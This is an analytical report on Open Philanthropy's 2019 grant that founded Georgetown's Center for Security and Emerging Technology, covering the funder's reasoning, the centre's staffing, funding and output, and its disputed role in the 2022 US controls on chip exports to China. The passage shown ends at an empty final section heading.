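# Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

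## What the grant paid for and why the funder made it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, in Washington, DC. Its staff study how artificial intelligence (AI), advanced computing and biotechnology affect national and international security. They write reports, brief officials and testify to Congress. The centre opened in early 2019 with start-up money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

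Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, and counts advanced AI among them. Open Philanthropy's AI spending belongs to this part. Its 2020 post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* placed that spending in its "longtermism-motivated portfolio" (longtermism is the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions). The post also lists several grants to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in the movement. CSET offered officials nonpartisan analysis of technology and security, and did not build its identity around the movement or its ideas.

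### The terms

Open Philanthropy granted Georgetown University $55 million over five years, according to the funder's public record of the award, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy and announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019) on 28 February 2019, the same day Georgetown did. Planning sessions for the centre date back to 2018, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

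Open Philanthropy described the grant as large compared with its other individual grants to date. It said this was partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. Even with the grant, it spent less per year on AI risk than on global health or scientific research.

The grant paid for a new institution with broad stated goals. CSET would assess technological developments around the world, especially in countries of interest to US policymakers. It would also write briefings with practical policy options and train people for jobs in the policy community. People in the field call this building AI policy capacity, meaning the people, institutions and knowledge that let a government make informed decisions about AI. Open Philanthropy published no targets or dates for these goals, so nobody can now judge the grant against targets set in advance.

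Long-term funding with few restrictions also shaped how the staff worked. Dewey Murdick, the founding head of data science and later the director, said in a CSET statement that it let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term project deliverables. He called the model unique among think tanks. A director has reason to praise his own centre, but the advantage he described is real enough, because researchers who must find a new sponsor for each project have little time for questions that no sponsor is asking yet.

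### The published case

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept up its pace, people would call on governments to act more and more often. It thought big funding decisions or regulation could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, but which actions would help depended on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. The funder therefore wanted policymakers to have better advice when the decisions came, and it called the shortage of such advice one of the most important gaps it knew of in the field. Helen Toner, another of the founders, similarly told CSET in a 2025 interview that decision-makers had lacked independent, technically informed analysis of AI.

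Open Philanthropy thought that security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. It took the point from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted that the US military has strong reasons to seek superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems led him to expect that complex, opaque and novel technologies, interacting with one another, would produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that no single component has. His example was the First World War, which he saw as a consequence of how states had adapted to new technology. He added that powerful technologies spread, and that some of those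 who acquire them will have lower safety standards. His remedies included careful design, contingency planning and international cooperation.

Open Philanthropy counted accidents, arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes among the most important potential risks from advanced AI, and thought that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. A lead over rivals does not reduce these risks. A country can be years ahead and still field a system that fails in a crisis. Its lead may even add to the danger if a rival skips tests to catch up, or strikes early because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. Officials who took these risks seriously could be especially important in reducing them.

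Danzig's report is weaker support for the grant than it looks, because the funder had helped pay for it. Open Philanthropy had given CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish a manuscript he had already drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches. Toner investigated that grant as an Open Philanthropy employee. In 2018 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $400,352 so that Danzig could keep taking his ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad. It disclosed on the CSET grant page that it had funded outreach about the report. Danzig had reached his view before he received the money, and he knew the Pentagon from inside, but the account of what Washington was missing and the plan to fix it came from the same small group of people.

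The final reason Open Philanthropy gave for the grant was the people involved. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence community, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. He had also spent years working in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on cultured meat. Open Philanthropy believed that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar, and that no one else combined these traits with his government experience to the same degree. It judged his reputation from conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, who spoke on background, so outsiders cannot assess what they said.

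Matheny's team had similar credentials. William Hannas had been the Central Intelligence Agency's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the highest US military court. Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing before joining the center.

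Open Philanthropy's case for the grant rests mainly on the forecast of growing demand and the choice of people. The case also assumes that better-informed officials would reduce the risks that worried the funder, and this assumption needs more support. It holds only if the information makes officials warier of accidents and races. Information can just as well help a determined official pursue superiority more skilfully. The funder trusted Matheny and his colleagues to supply the caution, and it set out no other mechanism that would.

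### Hits, failures and harm

Open Philanthropy called the grant "an excellent bet" within its "hits-based" framework, which means funding projects that will often fail in the hope that a few large successes justify the whole. The 2020 post opens with an example of the kind of success it wanted. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for the task force on controlling the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Within the year the two senators introduced a bill Carter had helped draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

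A policy centre hopes its reports will reach a senator and lead to a statute, as this foundation-funded report did. Open Philanthropy offered the story only as an example of how much the governance of a technology can achieve, and warned against treating it as a template for AI. It is also a hand-picked success, and foundations have paid for many reports that no senator acted on.

A portfolio of this kind can succeed even if many of its grants achieve nothing, but grants that do damage are harder to offset. In AI policy, Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm overall, a problem it called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift development to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might ease political tensions through economic growth, or it might leave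 too little time to make the technology safe.

The post uses a hypothetical $1 million grant to show how sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm, lowers expected value. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If it instead has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of producing nothing, its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units. The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

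If *q* is the chance of the equal-sized harm, the expected value is 40 − 100*q*. It reaches zero when *q* is 40%, where harm is as likely as benefit. The first and third rows below are Open Philanthropy's own cases, and the rest follow from the same formula.

| Chance of +100 | Chance of −100 | Chance of no effect | Expected value | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 | $25,000 |
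| 40% | 10% | 50% | 30 | about $33,300 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | no price buys a gain |

As the chance of harm rises, the cost per unit of expected benefit climbs slowly at first and then very fast. A funder that requires a minimum benefit per dollar, as Open Philanthropy does, will therefore reject a grant well before its expected value reaches zero. A larger harm also lowers the break-even probability. If the bad outcome were twice as large as the good one, a 20% chance of it would cancel the expected gain.

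Open Philanthropy never published figures of this sort for CSET, but it did explain how the centre fitted its priorities. It avoided many specific policy goals because it was unsure whether they would do good or harm, and in 2020 it still had no settled list of goals that it was confident would help. It preferred to support research, the training of talented people, and better advice for governments on matters such as technology competition between great powers. CSET was its leading example of support for better government advice.

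A funder that pays for advice doesn't have to choose the policy, but it gives up control of what the advisers conclude. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the centre sets its agenda from policymakers' questions and its own staff's proposals. It does not lobby for specific actions, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security. Toner has said that CSET has no house view and that colleagues can disagree even on contentious issues. It is still uncertain whether the grant does good or harm, because officials who read the analysis will eventually act on it. The most important case is export controls on chips, where CSET's influence is disputed.

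### Four reservations

Open Philanthropy published its doubts about the grant along with its reasons for making it. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative and poorly understood, so it thought the grant might come too early for anyone to give useful advice. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI as a security issue and prompt heavy regulation before regulation could do good, although it expected the centre to communicate carefully. The case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET's plans and its alignment with them. It also noted that any new organisation faces serious difficulties, many of them unforeseen.

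The worry about regulation is a concrete example of uncertainty about whether the grant would do good or harm. The list omits the danger that a centre for security analysis, with staff from the security agencies, might strengthen the pursuit of superiority it was supposed to temper. The funder's own reference to Danzig brings this danger to mind.

### Renewal after the director left

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy added $8 million for general support, and its notice still named Matheny as the centre's leader. On 8 March 2021 CSET announced that Matheny was joining the Biden White House, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He had led the centre for about 26 months of a 60-month grant. FedScoop reported that Murdick took over as interim director.

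Matheny's departure met the condition Open Philanthropy had set for reconsidering its support. Five months later, in August 2021, it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, the notice on the website of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gives the purpose as general support and mentions neither his departure nor any review that followed it. Open Philanthropy may well have considered the question privately and concluded that the centre could do without its founder. By then it had two years of work to judge, and Murdick had been there from the start. But a funder thinking of copying the grant cannot learn from the public record how Open Philanthropy decided to continue its support.

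In the statement that included Murdick's remarks, CSET put the increase at $42 million and total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. That total is consistent with the funder's three published grants, which add up to $101.92 million. In its annual report for 2023, CSET (2023) also listed Open Philanthropy as the only funder in the bracket of $100 million and above. The $42 million increase is about $3.1 million more than the August grant, and neither organisation has explained the difference.

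CSET called the new money a "vote of confidence" in its work and its policy outcomes, but Open Philanthropy seems never to have published an evaluation of the grant. The funder's two notices from 2021 report no results. A renewal on this scale shows that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but not why it was satisfied or whether the centre had made officials any more careful about accidents and races.

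Murdick led CSET for nearly five years, according to its newsletter (CSET, 2025). Toner succeeded him as interim executive director on 2 September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but the word no longer appears in her CSET staff profile or in Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*. Toner, the centre's third director, is one of its founders and a former employee of its main funder.

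### Who has paid since

Other donors began giving early, but they gave much less than Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* records a two-year, $2 million grant in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity. By the end of 2023, when CSET had 63 full-time staff, no donor apart from Open Philanthropy had given more than $6 million. Even if every other donor had given the maximum in its bracket, Open Philanthropy would have supplied more than four-fifths of the total. In 2023 Murdick wrote that the centre would diversify its funding.

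CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) does not include Open Philanthropy in its list of donors for 2025. Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, as did the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations. Apple, the defence contractor Leidos, the chip designer Nvidia, Richard Danzig and others gave smaller sums.

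The minimums of these brackets add up to only about $2.4 million, whereas Open Philanthropy gave an average of roughly $14.6 million a year between 2019 and 2025. The top bracket has no ceiling, so the true total could be much higher. The centre's cumulative donor list now places Open Philanthropy in a bracket that starts at $10 million, which is too wide to show whether it has made a new gift. It is not yet public whether CSET has found a lasting replacement for its founding funder or is still partly spending that funder's earlier grants.

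## How the centre gained a hearing in Washington

Officials would not read CSET's work just because a large grant had paid for it. The centre's founders had this audience in mind when they decided where to house it, who should lead it, whom to hire, how to describe its subject and how to fund it. Toner explained most of these choices in a July 2019 interview, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), when the centre was about six months old. She thought officials' unmet demand for good analysis of AI had mattered most in getting the centre started, followed by Matheny and Georgetown.

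### The founders' choices

Georgetown gave CSET a name that people in security policy already respected. Toner said that the university's experts, its contacts among decision-makers and an enthusiastic dean had made the centre much easier to start. Jason Matheny, its director, also mentioned the many alumni working in policy and the centre's offices next to the Capitol in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*. The founders could instead have set up an independent nonprofit, which would have had to earn its own reputation, or a programme inside an existing think tank, which would probably have had less say over its hiring and agenda. A drawback of universities is that they pull researchers towards journal articles and tenure. CSET avoided this by employing no tenure-track academics, as Toner told 80,000 Hours in 2025.

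A university also has its own legal interests. When a CSET author was threatened with a libel suit, Georgetown at first refused to cover the cost of a claim, according to the Wikipedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. A centre that names foreign companies in its reports needs that protection, and a founder would do well to agree on it with the host university before publishing.

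Matheny said that in government he had made high-stakes decisions about technology with less data and analysis than he wanted, because time was short or the right experts were out of reach. He now meant to produce that kind of analysis, and he had government contacts. The founders might have chosen a scholar, or Toner herself, but she had only just moved to Washington, had never worked for the US government and was still applying for a green card. The drawback of choosing a well-connected director was that the government might want to rehire him, and Matheny returned to it after about two years.

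The founding staff combined former security officials with people from the AI industry, including DeepMind's former principal for research and strategy and a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. Former officials know which office makes a decision and what it can legally do, and technical staff can tell when a claim about AI makes no sense. Toner liked to test claims by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and checking whether the sentence still made sense, a method she thought she had picked up from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. In mid-2019, though, CSET was still looking for a full-time machine-learning specialist, and it asked two non-resident fellows at leading AI companies to catch its mistakes. This was practical but created an obvious conflict of interest, since the centre might advise on regulating those companies.

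CSET presented AI to policymakers as a matter of national and international security, which let it join a conversation that Washington was already having about China. Toner described the earlier difficulty in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. She said that around 2017, AI specialists offered technical reasons why there was no AI race with China, but security officials saw AI as one small part of a much wider competition and disregarded those arguments. CSET could have taken a broader view, as the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford did, but it would then have had less to offer officials with immediate decisions to make.

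The framing still left some room for caution. Matheny warned in his launch interview that current AI systems were brittle and easy to fool. Toner told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that treating AI as a device to lock inside the country's borders would lead it to make mistakes. CSET also urged the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a national AI test bed and technical standards for AI safety and reliability. But CSET took many of its topics from conversations with officials, who in 2019 mostly asked about competition with China.

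Open Philanthropy's long, flexible grant let researchers spend months on a question and made it easier to recruit people to an untried organisation, but it also made CSET heavily dependent on one donor. The usual alternative is a grant like the Hewlett Foundation's, which ran for 24 months and specified the four areas that CSET's cybersecurity programme would begin with. CSET would have needed eleven such grants at once to match the $11 million a year it started with.

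### From a question to a briefing

Most CSET projects begin with something officials want to know, which the researchers narrow to a question they can answer. In 2019 Toner expected a typical project to take several months and end in a long report with a shorter companion, such as an opinion article. Staff then use the report to get meetings, since a new publication gives them a reason to call and officials a reason to invite them in. The centre also answers narrower questions from particular agencies at short notice.

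The data science team gives the analysts material that other think tanks rarely have. Its founding hypothesis was that intelligence agencies had overlooked useful information in research papers, investment records, job postings and CVs because anyone could get it. CSET now has nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, according to its *Who We Are*. Much of the work is cleaning them. To count Google's papers, for example, a program has to match "Google London" and "DeepMind" to the same company. The team also builds free online tools, including a map of scientific research and a guide to the chip supply chain.

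CSET's translators work mainly from Chinese. By the end of 2023 they had translated 510 documents, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan. CSET had published 192 of the translations, and the rest were for its own analysts and outsiders who had requested them.

Publishing the research openly also helped inside government. Toner told ChinaTalk that officials often cannot share their own agencies' reports because they are classified, but can send a colleague a link to the centre's work. Her example was a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and what talent it needed to do so.

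CSET staff also brief officials in person and work with congressional offices on legislation. The centre does not lobby, so its help is limited to analysis and options. Toner thought CSET could work out specific plans that officials lacked the time to develop, and she did not expect most of its value to come from brilliant new ideas. In an early project on AI talent, researchers studied how students and specialists moved between countries, and a fellow turned the findings into proposed changes to skilled-worker visas and green cards. According to CSET, the government's National AI Advisory Committee, which could only advise, cited CSET heavily in its first report in May 2023 and highlighted the centre's immigration recommendations.

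### Four pieces of work and what became of them

CSET's study of Chinese military contracts illustrates its method. China's leaders want the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian companies and universities, a policy called military-civil fusion, and US officials wanted to know whether this was happening. CSET had already examined nearly 350 contracts from 2020 (*Military-Civil Fusion*). For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), its researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned defence companies won the largest contracts, Toner told ChinaTalk, but most contracts went to private companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry.

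The Wall Street Journal covered the report as an exclusive. In October 2025 CSET held a conference on it, with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, as the main speaker. CSET also credits the report with informing congressional oversight of chip exports to China, but does not say which inquiry or decision it changed. The report's data come from published notices, which omit whatever the PLA buys in secret, and the close analysis covers only about a fifth of the winners.

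The researchers could not control how others used their findings. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the study, worried about the momentum in Washington behind what he called "the sledgehammer approach", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. His co-author Cole McFaul thought the range of technologies in the contracts showed how little the United States could do to constrain China's military modernisation. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 sequel by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, covered what the PLA had asked suppliers to offer rather than what it had bought. The requests included tools to support commanders' decisions and combine data from many sensors.

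CSET helped the Biden administration with a policy it was already considering, which was to restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies. CSET staff asked officials how they would enforce such controls, what data they had and what data they would need. In February 2023 Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 US investors in Chinese AI companies and called for more detailed data on these investments. President Biden issued an executive order on outbound investment later that year, and CSET says it reflected some of the policies in their report. The debate was at its height when the report came out, so officials could have reached the same policies without it. It is more likely that CSET improved the questions officials asked about enforcement.

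The smallest project, CSET's short explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models, has the clearest link to a decision. According to Toner, staff at a government agency told CSET that the explainer had directly shaped which of these terms the agency used in an influential policy document. This testimony is useful because it came from the explainer's users, and the choice matters because wording can determine which systems a policy covers. But Toner did not name the agency or the document, so outsiders cannot check the account.

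Before the US military can use a piece of software, officials have to grant an Authorization to Operate, a formal finding that the software is secure enough. In CSET's August 2026 report *Outpaced*, Katherine Carroll examines why a decade of reforms failed to speed up this process, looking at the underlying laws and the competing incentives of the people involved. She wants software to reach soldiers faster without becoming less secure, and security is the part that matters most to a funder worried about accidents. Congress had already held a hearing on the subject in 2024, so the report had a ready audience, but it is too recent to judge its effect.

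### Training people and sending them into government

In 2019 Toner described training as one of CSET's two main goals, alongside research. She saw a shortage of people who understood machine learning and could also explain it to an under-secretary of defence in terms relevant to the job. CSET therefore recruits research fellows early in their careers, usually with a graduate degree and a couple of years' experience, and has them lead projects. Some finish their time at the centre working in a government agency. CSET's *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders* lists only one current placement, Josh Goldstein at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

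CSET also had 37 student interns from Georgetown in 2023, and in 2024 it added a nine-week summer programme for students from historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. CSET says those interns each completed a research project and practised briefing policymakers.

The best-known moves from CSET into government came at the start of the Biden administration. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in January 2021. Matheny joined the administration in March. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET faculty fellow, joined the White House in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. Saif Khan, who had worked on semiconductors at CSET, also served at the National Security Council. According to CSET, other former staff were working in Congress and elsewhere in government by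 August 2021.

These appointments gave CSET's ideas a direct route into the White House, but the centre cannot take full credit for the hiring. Matheny had already run a government research agency and Chhabra had served on President Obama's National Security Council staff, so an incoming administration might well have hired both men anyway. For people like them, CSET was partly a place to work between government jobs, which is useful but differs from training newcomers. The research fellows' careers would be a better test of whether CSET prepares newcomers for government. CSET's annual reports for 2023 to 2025 give figures for briefings, publications and newsletter subscribers, but no total for alumni in public service, let alone one that separates newcomers from returning officials.

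### Output and influence

CSET grew quickly, to more than 50 full-time staff by August 2021. It had published more than 120 reports by then and more than 250 by the end of 2023. The money produced research at a steady rate, but these figures don't show whether anyone acted on it.

Some measures that seem closer to influence also need careful reading. CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" for 2023, but about half were media interviews and quotations. The roughly 300 briefings and the eight appearances before Congress and other official bodies are more useful figures, though a briefing proves only that an official made time for it. Citations are better evidence because they show that someone at least found a report worth using. By 2021, the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had all cited CSET. The National Security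 Commission on AI had too, but that is weaker evidence because Matheny was one of its members.

Much of the testimony about CSET's influence comes from people close to it. Toner is a founder and now leads the centre. Schneider had named it ChinaTalk's think tank of the year in 2022. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who introduced it in 2025 as possibly the most influential think tank on AI and security, had disclosed in 2019 that his organisation and CSET shared a major donor. These ties don't make the praise false, and the Republican committee chairman who spoke at CSET's conference had no evident reason to flatter it. The evidence shows that CSET gained access to policymakers under both parties, but it is much weaker on what officials would have done without the centre.

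### Whether others copied the model, and whether they could

Toner has said that one of CSET's founding goals was to show other think tanks a different way to work. She cites two changes as evidence of success: RAND, a large research organisation, now has a big programme on technology and security, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) now publishes more translations and data graphics.

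The RAND example supports a narrower claim, because Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022 and may have brought the method with him. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $2.5 million in 2025 for work on emerging technology. In 2019, Toner had named RAND's early work on nuclear deterrence as the example CSET hoped to follow, so the influence went both ways. The changes at CSIS may be partly due to CSET, but cheaper tools may also have contributed. Schneider said he could now build in two hours the kind of data graphic that he once thought required a team and budget like CSET's.

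Schneider also believes that CSET exists only because of Matheny. He says the funders had not noticed the security risks of China's progress in AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. He probably overstates their ignorance, since Open Philanthropy was already paying for Danzig's work on military technology, and Toner had worked on AI and national security there before she left for Beijing. But the funder's case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny, and it would probably not have given the same money to a new centre under an unknown director.

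The centre kept its main donor and went on growing after he left, which shows that it needed him less once it was running. A founder who wanted to repeat the experiment would therefore need someone of similar standing for the launch and the first few years, and would have to find that person in a more crowded field. Toner recalled that when CSET's founders proposed a whole organisation for technology and security, people asked whether they meant about four people. A new centre today would compete with RAND, CSIS and CSET itself.

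## Tracing one result: the controls on chip exports to China

In October 2022 the Biden administration all but stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Wiblin told Toner in 2025 that CSET was one of the groups whose analysis had led to controls of this kind, and he counted them among the centre's big influences. The controls count in the grant's favour only if CSET helped to cause them and they did some good.

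### The chokepoint argument

CSET started in 2019 by studying the talent, data and computing power that progress in AI depends on. The work on computing power led its researchers to chips. Toner told 80,000 Hours that this research focused on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, the machines inside a chip factory or "fab", rather than on the chips themselves.

Her reason was that she judges any export control by what the buyer will do instead. A country that refuses to sell light bulbs achieves nothing, because the buyer can easily buy them elsewhere. A refusal works only at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that the buyer can't soon find another.

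*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) called lithography the primary chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it. Khan put the price of one machine at more than $100 million. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only suppliers of the next-best type, argon fluoride immersion machines. Chip design software was another chokepoint. American companies held 96% of that market, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021).

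*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) used these facts to propose a strategy. Chinese fabs depend on imported machines, so if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withhold them, China has to keep buying its best chips from American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. Those countries can then refuse chips to China's military and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else. Khan and Flynn estimated that the controls could cut China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% after adjusting for the quality of the chips.

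Khan's 2021 report also considered which chipmaking tools the controls should cover. Engineers label each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. If the controls covered tools for chips of 45 nm and below, the chips China could still make would be about 25 times as costly as the best then available, but toolmakers would lose access to a market worth $9.6 billion in 2021. If the controls covered only tools for chips of 16 nm and below, China's chips would be five times as costly and the lost market would be $1.1 billion. Khan thought that controls starting at 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer.

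CSET's reports broadly support Toner's account. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) called equipment controls a high priority but thought wider controls on AI chips "likely to be counter productive" until the equipment controls were in place. He cited an American ban on selling Intel's Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer. China used processors of its own design instead, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

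CSET also addressed controls on the chips themselves. Controlling the machines was meant to give governments leverage over who could buy chips, and Khan described in detail how to use that leverage, including on chips that foreign factories make with American tools and on computing power that customers rent through the cloud. But he argued that governments should broadly permit chip sales for peaceful commercial use, because a wide ban could do severe and irreparable harm to the American chip industry.

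### The rules of 7 October 2022

CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* reports that before the new rules, US export lists did not cover graphics processing units, the chips most often used to train AI systems, and officials approved most licence applications for listed goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, announced the change in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to sell high-end chips to China, or any of a wide range of goods meant for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply Chinese factories that made processors at 16 or 14 nm or below, or advanced memory chips. Americans needed a licence to help such factories. The bureau said it aimed to keep the technology out of China's weapons and military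 planning and to prevent human rights abuses.

According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the chip rule covered chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Chips for data centres met both conditions, while those in games consoles did not. Officials would by default deny licences for sales to any buyer in China, including an American company with a data centre there.

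The rules matched Khan's advice closely on equipment and much less closely on chips.

| Issue | Khan's advice, January 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced Chinese-owned fabs | Presume against a licence | Presume against a licence |
| Threshold for processors | 28 or 16 nm would last better than 45 nm | 16 or 14 nm and below |
| Foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt existing ones under conditions | Decide case by case |
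| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Control key parts of EUV machines | Require licences for a wider range of parts |
| Advanced chips for commercial buyers | Broadly permit | Presume against a licence |
| Advanced chips made abroad with US tools | Restrict narrowly, if allies will not cooperate | Restrict worldwide |
| Allies | Act together with other producing countries | Consult them, then announce US rules |

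### How much of this was CSET's doing?

Khan published his fullest plan in the month that President Biden took office, and the rules followed 21 months later, so the timing is consistent with CSET having influenced them. But Washington and its allies had begun to act before CSET published anything on chips. The first Trump administration had already taken action against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. In 2019 the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* credits President Trump with this restriction. CSET's first brief on lithography came out in December 2019, so its published work probably contributed little to the EUV restriction, the best-known chokepoint control.

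Officials had also already used the main legal tool, the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended it to stop factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei without a licence. Khan reported that TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, complied. CSIS found the enforcement methods in the October 2022 controls very similar to those that had forced Huawei's chip design business out of the market for several years.

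Besides CSET, the National Security Commission on AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also advocated equipment controls, according to CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*. The commission recommended controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment" (quoted by the lawyer Abdelhady). The commission was not fully independent of CSET, because Matheny sat on it and it cited CSET's work, so some of CSET's influence may have passed through it.

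The ban on chip sales to commercial buyers is the hardest part to trace to CSET's reports. CSIS argues that officials had given up trying to separate civilian from military customers because shell companies kept supplying the Chinese military with banned Xeon chips. Flynn had cited a ban on Xeon chips when warning that such bans create Chinese competitors. But the October package met his main condition by restricting chipmaking equipment and chips together. In September, when only the chip restrictions were public, critics raised much the same objection as Flynn had. The officials who designed the package evidently understood how the two parts worked together, which CSET had explained in print more than two years earlier.

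The strongest evidence of a direct link is the role of the centre's former staff. WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The article names Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan among them. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's primary funder and also paid for CSET, but the article discloses this tie and criticises the thinking behind the controls.

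Two of these officials have since described views close to CSET's. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said he arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. Chhabra argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that America's advantage depends on controlling chipmaking technology for as long as China can't make its own. Neither remark shows where the speaker got the idea. Any part Matheny played in the rules came before he left for RAND, three months before they were released.

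The writer Jacob Davis went much further in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, writing in 2024 that the rules gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET. He pointed out that senior White House officials who were well placed to dictate the rules had earlier, as CSET members or alumni, written and spoken about using export controls to slow China's AI. This shows they had motive and opportunity, but not that the centre directed them. People who leave a think tank for government answer to new superiors, see secret intelligence and face new political pressures. These officials also approved a chip ban that CSET had advised against in print.

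Toner claims less, saying only that CSET identified the equipment chokepoints and the government later controlled them. The documents support her, but she leaves out the people the grant supported who later took government jobs. CSET probably improved the design of the equipment rules and perhaps sped them up, but after its actions against Huawei, Washington would probably have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking anyway. CSET's published advice isn't responsible for the ban on commercial chip sales. But if the WIRED account is right, people the grant had supported helped write that ban, and a funder that counts their appointments as a success also has to count what they did in office.

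### What the controls achieved

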